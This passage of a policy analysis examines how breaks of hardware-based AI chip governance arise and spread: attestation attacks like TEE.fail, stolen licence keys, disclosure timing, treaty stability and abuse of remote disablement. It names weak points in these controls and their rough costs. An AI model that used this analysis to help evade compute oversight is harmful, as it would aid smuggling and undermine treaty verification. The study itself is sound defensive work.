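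Chuang and colleagues report that some services relying on TEEs have responded by beginning to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list. A regulator could similarly accept reports only from registered chips at sites it inspects. Researchers have kept finding other weaknesses. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to a paper on how a malicious cloud company could infer customers' data from shared parts of the processor. Intel says careful programming can prevent this.

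| | checkm8 | EntrySign | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2019 | February 2025, tools in March | October 2025 |
| Known cost | Most of a year's work by the finder | Not public | Equipment under $1,000, plus labour |
| Chips affected | Apple A5 to A11 | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Recent Intel and AMD server processors; Nvidia's attestation indirectly |
| What the attacker needs | The phone, a computer and a cable | Administrator access | The server, second-hand electronics and soldering tools |
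| Remedy | New chips | Firmware and microcode updates | No repair for existing processors; checks on location and identity |

### How long a published break does damage

A patchable flaw starts a race between people installing the fix and people using the exploit. Suppose a firmware flaw affects 100,000 governed chips. The owners of 90,000 are willing to update, and every 60 days they patch half of their chips that are still vulnerable. The owners of the other 10,000 want to escape the controls and refuse the fix. If the finder waits 78 days after the fix is released before publishing his tools, as Google did with EntrySign, about 37,000 of the willing owners' chips are still vulnerable, as are all 10,000 chips whose owners refused the fix. The wait protects many willing owners from outsiders but has no effect on those 10,000 chips, which concern the regulator most.

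A compulsory update changes this only if the finder waits long enough before publishing. Under the proposal by Petrie and colleagues, a chip might stop working after about three months without an update. Publication after 78 days would leave an owner who didn't want to update almost two weeks to use the break to disable the requirement. The finder should therefore publish only after the last update deadline has passed.

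The race may also become harder for manufacturers to win. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that an Anthropic programme has found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that some maintainers cannot keep up. In response, the United States has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that helps check AI-discovered flaws and decide which to fix first. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, says that participation is voluntary and that Gold Eagle does not replace ordinary disclosure. Gold Eagle deals with software, so it could help with a governed chip's firmware but not with its physical protection.

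An unpatchable flaw remains exploitable until the owner replaces the chip. If an owner bought equal numbers of vulnerable chips in each of the five years before the flaw was published and keeps each chip for five years, 40 per cent will still be in use three years after publication. A smuggler who cannot easily buy replacements would probably keep vulnerable chips longer.

Publishing a physical method removes the cost of research but not of equipment and labour. Suppose each server takes three hours of work, or $150, and one set of equipment is enough for all of an owner's servers. If publishing a cheaper method cuts the equipment cost from $170,000 to $1,000, the cost per server falls from $8,650 to $200 for an owner with 20 servers, but only from $320 to $151 for an owner with 1,000. Publication therefore helps small operators most, because they could not have paid for the expensive version.

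TEE.fail is more dangerous than this calculation suggests, because the attacker may need to do the physical work only once. If the checker accepts any genuine Intel key, one stolen key can sign reports for thousands of machines. A regulator can prevent this by registering every chip and expecting exactly one report from each.

### Whether openness helps against an unwilling owner

Supporters of publishing hardware breaks argue that defenders learn from them, sellers of breaks lose their monopoly, and regulators stop believing false reports. Opponents reply that publication gives breaks to people who could never have found them on their own. Both sides usually assume that the device's owner is the victim and wants the fix, but the owner of a governed chip may be the attacker.

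Such an owner will not install a fix voluntarily, so what the manufacturer learns helps only if someone can compel him to install it. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how attestation lets anyone relying on a machine compare its report with a signed reference after an update and decide whether to trust it. A regulator could use these reports to refuse new licences to chips that had not been updated. But this fails if the owner can forge the report, and the TEE.fail attack worked on fully updated machines.

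An owner can also choose to attack an old machine. Intel said that the researcher who claimed to have extracted the Gemini Lake key had used flaws Intel had already addressed, some known since 2017, on systems without the latest protections. This reassures people who keep their own computers up to date, but an owner who wants to extract a key can look for a machine that hasn't been updated, if its key would help to expose others of the same model.

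Once a break is public, its sellers lose their monopoly, and a chip owner who wants to use it no longer has to pay. A smuggling network with 50,000 chips would save only $400 a chip on a $20 million break. An owner with 100 chips could never have afforded that break, so he would have it only because it was published.

The argument about false reports is much stronger. Suppose owners of 50,000 chips already have a secret break and are forging their reports, and publication would give it to owners of another 20,000. The regulator would then stop trusting the reports and send inspectors. If the inspectors stopped more than 29 per cent of the 70,000 chips from running without controls, fewer than 50,000 would remain uncontrolled, and publication would have helped. More generally, if *k* chips belong to owners who already have the break and *m* to owners who would gain it, publication helps if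 inspectors stop more than *m*/(*k* + *m*) of the chips from running without controls.

If nobody else has the break, *k* is zero and publication can only increase the number of uncontrolled chips. The finder rarely knows whether anyone else has it. Ablon and Bogart found low rediscovery rates, which suggests that he may well be alone, but exploits are also stolen and resold, which is a reason for doubt.

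He could also disclose only part of the break, by telling the manufacturer and the regulator how it works and telling the public only which chips it affects. The regulator could then send inspectors, and small operators would not get a tool they could use. This would work less well if experts could tell where to look from the public description alone, or if the regulator ignored him, in which case a public demonstration might be the only way to make it act.

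### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies that find a flaw face a similar choice between disclosing it so that the manufacturer can fix it and keeping it for intelligence and police work. Agencies decide together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The White House has listed four groups of interests for them to weigh: defence; intelligence and law-enforcement operations; commerce; and international partnerships. Under the charter it published in 2017, they also consider how likely users are to install a fix.

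The US government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in 2023, including ten that it had decided to withhold in earlier reviews, according to the news article *U.S. Government Reveals Record of 39 Zero-Day Vulnerability Disclosures*. A decision to withhold can therefore be reversed. The government did not say how many vulnerabilities it reviewed or withheld, so these figures do not show how often it chooses disclosure.

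Suppose that an agency finds a break in a governed AI chip that both American companies and a rival state use. The four groups of interests would apply as follows:

- **Defence.** If outsiders can use the break remotely, American data centres need a fix. If it works only for the chip's owner, they are in little danger, but the rival could use it to forge reports.
- **Operations.** The agency may want to use the break against the rival's data centres. This favours secrecy, though less strongly if the break requires physical access that the agency does not have.
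- **Commerce.** O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could let manufacturers sell to countries that might otherwise face export controls. Publishing a break would put those sales at risk, and so would a later discovery that the government had hidden it.
- **International partnerships.** Allies may rely on the same reports to check the rival. They would have good reason to feel deceived if the agency let them continue to do so.

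The usual argument for disclosure, that most users will eventually install the fix, is weaker if updates are optional, because the rival can study the fix, learn of the flaw and leave its own chips unpatched. Without disclosure, the rival would have only a 26 per cent chance of finding the flaw within five years, at the 5.76 per cent annual rediscovery rate in Ablon and Bogart's data. That rate comes from software and may not apply to a state searching a few chip designs, but disclosure could still give the rival a break it would not otherwise have had.

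If updates are compulsory, disclosure looks much better, because a fix would also close the hole in the rival's chips. The agency should then report the flaw privately and keep the details secret until every chip has updated or stopped working.

No update can fix a boot ROM flaw in the chips the rival already has. The agency could still tell the manufacturer in confidence, so that new chips are made without the flaw, and warn the officials and allies who rely on reports from the old chips. Publishing the method would do little more to protect them and could give the rival a working break for years.

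## How one state's break affects governed chips elsewhere

Where attackers pass breaks to one another, a governed chip's security depends on the most capable attacker willing to share a method, as well as on the attacker who holds the chip. A regulator can judge the chip's security by its owner's abilities alone only if the owner has to find a break without help. Otherwise, a smuggler without a laboratory may be able to use a method that the best laboratory in the world has worked out.

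A state's break helps a smuggler elsewhere only if five conditions hold. The smuggler's chips must have the same design as the ones the state broke. People outside the state's own team must be able to make the method work. The state must be willing to share the method, or careless enough to lose it. The smuggler must be able to afford to use it. And it must reach him before anyone repairs the flaw. If any of these conditions fails, the smuggler has only the methods he can find himself.

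### How well the premises hold

Smugglers and states mostly want the same chips. Nvidia designed most of the AI accelerators in use in 2025 (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*), so a state that breaks Nvidia's current model has broken most of the chips a smuggler would buy. A manufacturer can limit how far a break spreads by varying its chips. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) suggests using separate licence keys for different batches, which would confine the damage from a stolen key to one batch.

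A modified firmware file is easier for others to reuse than a laboratory procedure, because the file does the same thing for everyone. The procedure depends partly on skill that operators gain through practice. Written instructions convey that skill badly, so a new user may ruin many chips while learning.

The most doubtful premise is that a state would deliberately share its method. In the earlier sharing game, a state gained by giving its method to a close ally but not to a rival. But a method can spread through carelessness alone. Trenchant and the CIA had strong reasons to keep their tools secret, and each lost them to a single employee.

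Almost anyone can afford to use a firmware exploit. Physical attacks vary in cost. The TEE.fail attack was cheap, but editing a circuit with an ion beam could cost more than the chip is worth.

The three-month updates that Petrie and colleagues propose could soon close a firmware flaw that the manufacturer knows about, but a hardware flaw could take years to repair. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new security hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A small correction to a boot ROM could reach new chips much sooner, as it did with the Nintendo Switch, but the old chips would still be useful for years.

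### A model of discovery and spread

Suppose that *n* programmes are looking for a break, and that each succeeds at a constant rate of λ a year, independently of the others. The first success then comes after 1/(*n*λ) years on average. If each programme alone would take ten years on average, λ is 0.1, and the first success among five programmes comes after two years on average. The chance of at least one success within five years is 39 per cent with one programme and 92 per cent with five.

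Once someone has a break, suppose that it reaches a given outsider at a rate of *s* a year and that the manufacturer repairs the flaw at a rate of *r* a year. The chance that the break arrives before the repair is

*s*/(*s* + *r*).

If the break takes three years on average to reach the outsider, *s* is 1/3. If repair takes six months on average, *r* is 2 and the chance is about 14 per cent. If repair takes five years on average, which is plausible for a boot ROM flaw, *r* is 0.2 and the chance is 62.5 per cent.

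These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast programmes would break governed chips, and the delays in known leaks range from weeks to years. But the model shows how much an outsider can gain from other people's work. A smuggler whose own programme would take 50 years on average has a 10 per cent chance of finding a break within five years. If he instead waits for one of the five programmes to succeed and for its method to reach him, his chance of having a break in that time is 60 per cent, provided nobody repairs the flaw.

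The most capable programme matters most, but only if its methods get out. Suppose one programme takes two years on average to find a break, and four others take 50 years each. The first break then comes after 1.7 years on average. But if the most capable programme never shares or loses its methods, outsiders have to wait for one of the other four, which takes 12.5 years on average. A regulator therefore needs to know both how skilled the best attackers are and how well they keep secrets.

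The chance that one particular outsider gets the break also understates the chance that any outsider does. With ten outsiders, each with an independent rate of 1/3, the chance that at least one gets it before a six-month repair is 62.5 per cent.

Real programmes are not independent. They use similar tools, so they may find the same flaw at about the same time, or all miss it. This makes breaks rarer but harder to contain. In the extreme case, all five programmes succeed together or not at all. The first break then takes ten years on average instead of two, but five holders have it at once. If each passes it on at a rate of 1/3 per year, the chance that it reaches a given outsider before a six-month repair rises from 14 to 45 per cent.

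Undetected breaks are a bigger problem, because a manufacturer cannot deliberately repair a flaw it does not know about. Suppose that it notices the break at a rate of *d* a year and then repairs the flaw at a rate of *f*. The chance that the break reaches the outsider first becomes

1 − *d*/(*d* + *s*) × *f*/(*f* + *s*).

If the manufacturer takes three years on average to notice the break and three months to repair it, this comes to 54 per cent. It would be 8 per cent if the manufacturer had known from the start. Cutting the repair time to one month would lower the 54 per cent only to 51, while noticing the break after one year on average would lower it to 31. Frequent updates are therefore much less useful without a good way to discover breaks.

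A regulator who counts only public breaks will also underestimate how often breaks happen. If the public learns of one break in five, the five programmes will seem to produce one every ten years when they actually produce one every two.

### Four breaks compared

The table covers a hypothetical case with a million governed chips of one design, where the regulator uses a different licence key for each batch of 50,000.

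| Break | Who gains | Chips exposed | What still limits its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware flaw | Any owner who obtains the exploit | Up to a million | Compulsory updates, once the manufacturer knows |
| Stolen licence key | The thief and his customers | One batch of 50,000 | The need for fresh licences |
| Attestation key from one machine | The owner of that machine and anyone he gives the key to | One, if the regulator registers every chip | Duplicate or conflicting reports |
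| Physical procedure | Owners with a suitable laboratory | As many as the laboratory can process | Labour, ruined chips and visible damage |

Firmware flaws spread most easily. Petrie and Aarne expect some companies to find such flaws or buy information about them, partly because a company caught using one could plausibly deny that it meant to cheat. They also mention errors in the rules a chip uses to classify its work. An owner who learns of such an error only has to arrange his computation so that the chip misclassifies it. This doesn't alter the chip, so an inspector who opens it will find no sign of tampering.

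In Petrie's design, a stolen licence key would be inconvenient to use, because its holder would have to keep signing new licences. Each chip contains thousands of small security blocks, and each block stops an essential piece of the chip's logic when its allowance runs out. To get a new allowance, the block generates a random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

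The thief's customers would therefore have to keep getting licences from him. In one calculation, Petrie uses 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need 100 million signatures a day. One ordinary server could produce them, but if the police seized it, all the customers' chips would soon stop. Customers would stop depending on the thief only if he gave them the key itself.

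An attestation key taken from one machine can do more damage in a cluster. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each chip encrypts its outgoing data with one session key, which it shares with every receiving chip. Someone who breaks a single receiver can read or imitate messages from every chip that sends to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their messages with a private key they never share, which would reveal the imitation.

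The broken chip could also falsify the recorded amount of computation for a whole training run. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each chip attach a "receipt" to its results, recording how much computation went into them. The chips add up the receipts to get the total for the trained model. If a broken chip issued a receipt that understated the computation behind a result, every later total that relied on it would be too low.

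By contrast, a physical attack on Petrie's design has to defeat the protection thousands of times on a single chip. An attacker with an ion beam would have to alter most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If he has to alter 1,000 blocks and each edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time, only about one chip in 23,000 comes through intact. If practice raises the success rate to 99.9 per cent, 37 per cent of chips do. Sharing the procedure could therefore still help, because a partner would receive settings that might have taken the first laboratory years to work out.

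The partner would still need 950 machines to edit 50,000 chips in a year, because at ten minutes an edit, each chip would occupy a machine for about a week. Petrie adds that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the tiny features on advanced AI chips.

### Whether published threat models allow for transfer

Ansari classifies attackers by their own capabilities and does not discuss one class supplying another. The conclusion that states' physical attacks do not scale largely holds even if those attacks spread, because a smuggler who learns one will probably be slower at it than the state. Ansari worries more that a state will plant a weakness in the supply chain. Spread makes this threat more serious, because anyone who learns how to use the weakness can use it on the whole production run. The state would want to keep it secret, but it could leak, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit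 did.

Petrie proposes looking for planted weaknesses by taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. If a factory has altered one chip in 100, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. The examiners would still have to recognise the alteration, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden circuits harder to find.

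Petrie designs mainly against a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats a state that openly unlocks its chips as a more ambitious case. The goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. For 10,000 chips, a billion dollars is $100,000 a chip, which is likely more than the chips are worth. But if the project sold its method to other owners and they used it on a million chips, the cost would fall to $1,000 a chip. Petrie does not consider such sales.

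The thousands of blocks also help only if an attacker has to defeat them separately. If they all have the same design, they all share any logical error in it, and no update can correct the error because the blocks are circuits. Petrie therefore proposes building several designs into each chip, some using different kinds of cryptography and some using none.

Attackers who share their results could overcome this defence sooner. Suppose a chip has three designs of block, and each takes a programme ten years to break on average. One programme working through them in turn would need 30 years on average, while three programmes that each attack one design and pool their results would need about 18.

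Petrie and colleagues aim to resist states with their sealed enclosure, which they call FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). But Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

Petrie and Aarne also come closest to considering transfer. Besides companies that buy information about firmware flaws, they discuss an enclosure that destroys the key to a chip's firmware when someone opens it. They object that attackers could unlock all their devices with one copy of the firmware, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

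However, they do not trace how a method spreads from one type of attacker to another. They expect a company that deceives its own regulator to rely on a few trusted employees, whereas a state that secretly violates a treaty might use hundreds of specialists and one that openly abandons it might use thousands. A company that obtained the state's method would no longer need a research team, so fewer people could inform on it. If each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of informing the regulator in a given year, a team of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of exposure that year, and a team of five has a 5 per cent chance.

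### Location reports, licences and treaties

When a break of location reporting spreads, the damage is roughly proportional to the number of chips whose owners use the break. If smugglers hide 20,000 chips out of a million, the regulator loses track of 2 per cent, and the reports from the other chips are still true. Honest owners may still suffer, because the United States might respond by extending its export controls to the countries the smuggled chips pass through.

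The servers that measure the chips' response times are a more central target than any single chip. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for the whole system. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attacker who interfered with a server's clock could make it misreport the response times of every chip it measures. They describe one method that still works when a certain percentage of the servers are compromised.

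A break of operating licences would probably increase smuggling as well as hide it. Suppose a smuggled chip is worth $2,000 for parts if its owner cannot get a licence, and $40,000 if he can unlock it. Few people would smuggle such chips before a break became available, but many might afterwards. The number of uncontrolled chips would keep growing after the break began to spread, so a regulator who counted only the chips already abroad would underestimate the damage.

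A break in one country can make treaty verification fail everywhere. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple model of when states would keep an agreement to limit AI development. They find the agreement stable if cheating is detected quickly enough that the cheater has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that follows. They assume that this race has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that states do not value winning it at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

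A short calculation gives about the same result. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe nothing. A state that cheats can expect

0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01,

which is almost exactly what it would get by complying. If a break lets it cheat unnoticed for longer and raises its chance of winning to 90 per cent, it can expect 1.22, so cheating pays. It does not need to have found the break itself. A state with poor laboratories that had always complied might start to cheat after buying one. The other states' chips would still work perfectly, but the agreement would no longer protect them.

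### Suspected breaks and false claims

A state might leave such an agreement merely because it suspects that its rival has a break. If the rival is cheating and has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a state that complies has an expected payoff of only 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.135. If it leaves and races on equal terms, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.675. It therefore does better to leave if it thinks the chance that the rival is cheating is more than 38 per cent.

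A hostile government or a prankster could try to push the state's estimate above that level with a false claim. Suppose the state starts at 10 per cent, and claims of a break are four times as likely to appear when the rival is cheating as when it is not. One claim raises the state's estimate to 31 per cent, and a second independent claim raises it to 64 per cent. But anonymous claims may not be independent, because one person can post several.

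Regulators can ask anyone who claims to have a break for the proof a careful buyer would demand, such as unlocking a chip that the regulators supply. A refusal proves little, though, because someone with a real break may not want to help regulators.

Overreacting to a false claim would be expensive. Suppose a regulator suspends a million chips for two weeks while it investigates. If each chip costs $40,000 and lasts five years, the idle hardware alone costs the owners about $300 million, while the false claim may have cost nothing to make. But doing nothing is risky if the claim is true. The regulator could instead suspend only the affected batch, or inspect a sample of sites while the other chips keep running.

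Petrie and colleagues would combine the chips with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage. A suspected break would then be less damaging, because each state would have other evidence about whether its rival was cheating. Inspection is most useful against physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think defeating seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide.

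### Turning the controls against lawful owners

If a chip stops working without a licence, anyone who can prevent it from getting one can switch it off. Petrie considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the licence keys, which would disable the chips permanently, and one who cuts the connection between the chips and the licensing office. The proposed defences are encrypted backups of the keys in several places and licences that last for days, which would leave time to deliver new ones by satellite or carry them to the data centre on a storage device. Such attacks would harm only law-abiding owners, since anyone who had broken the licence check on their chips would no longer need licences.

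Petrie and Aarne also worry that a state might help design the hardware and hide a means of sabotage in it. A signal or a timer could disable the chips openly, or the chips could make occasional errors that slow research, much as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges. A second state that stole the signal could disable chips in countries the first state never meant to harm.

Governments that buy chips may fear the lawful issuer of licences as much as they fear a saboteur. Ansari argues that remote disablement would give the few countries that produce the chips, chiefly the United States, power over essential infrastructure, and that importing countries would resist this. A country that feared losing its data centres in a dispute would have a defensive reason to look for a break, even if it intended to follow every rule. If this fear raised the number of programmes in the model from five to ten, the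 average time to the first break would fall from two years to one, and the break could then spread to smugglers.

Petrie and colleagues would reduce this fear by requiring several governments to approve new rules or licences. Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but makes it easier for a few governments to block a licence. If any five of seven governments must sign, a thief needs to steal five keys, but three governments can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If only three must sign, a thief needs just three keys, but five governments would have to refuse to stop the chips.

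Compulsory updates create a similar difficulty, because a regulator could use them to impose harsh new rules. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that owners could always return to a permanently approved version of the firmware, which might enforce only a limit on cluster size. This would protect owners from an overreaching regulator, but an attacker could also return to that version and exploit any flaw in it, even after later versions had fixed the flaw.

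Such a flaw could last as long as one in the boot ROM. Designers could make a flaw less likely by keeping the permanent version very small, as Microsoft did with the Xbox One's boot ROM.
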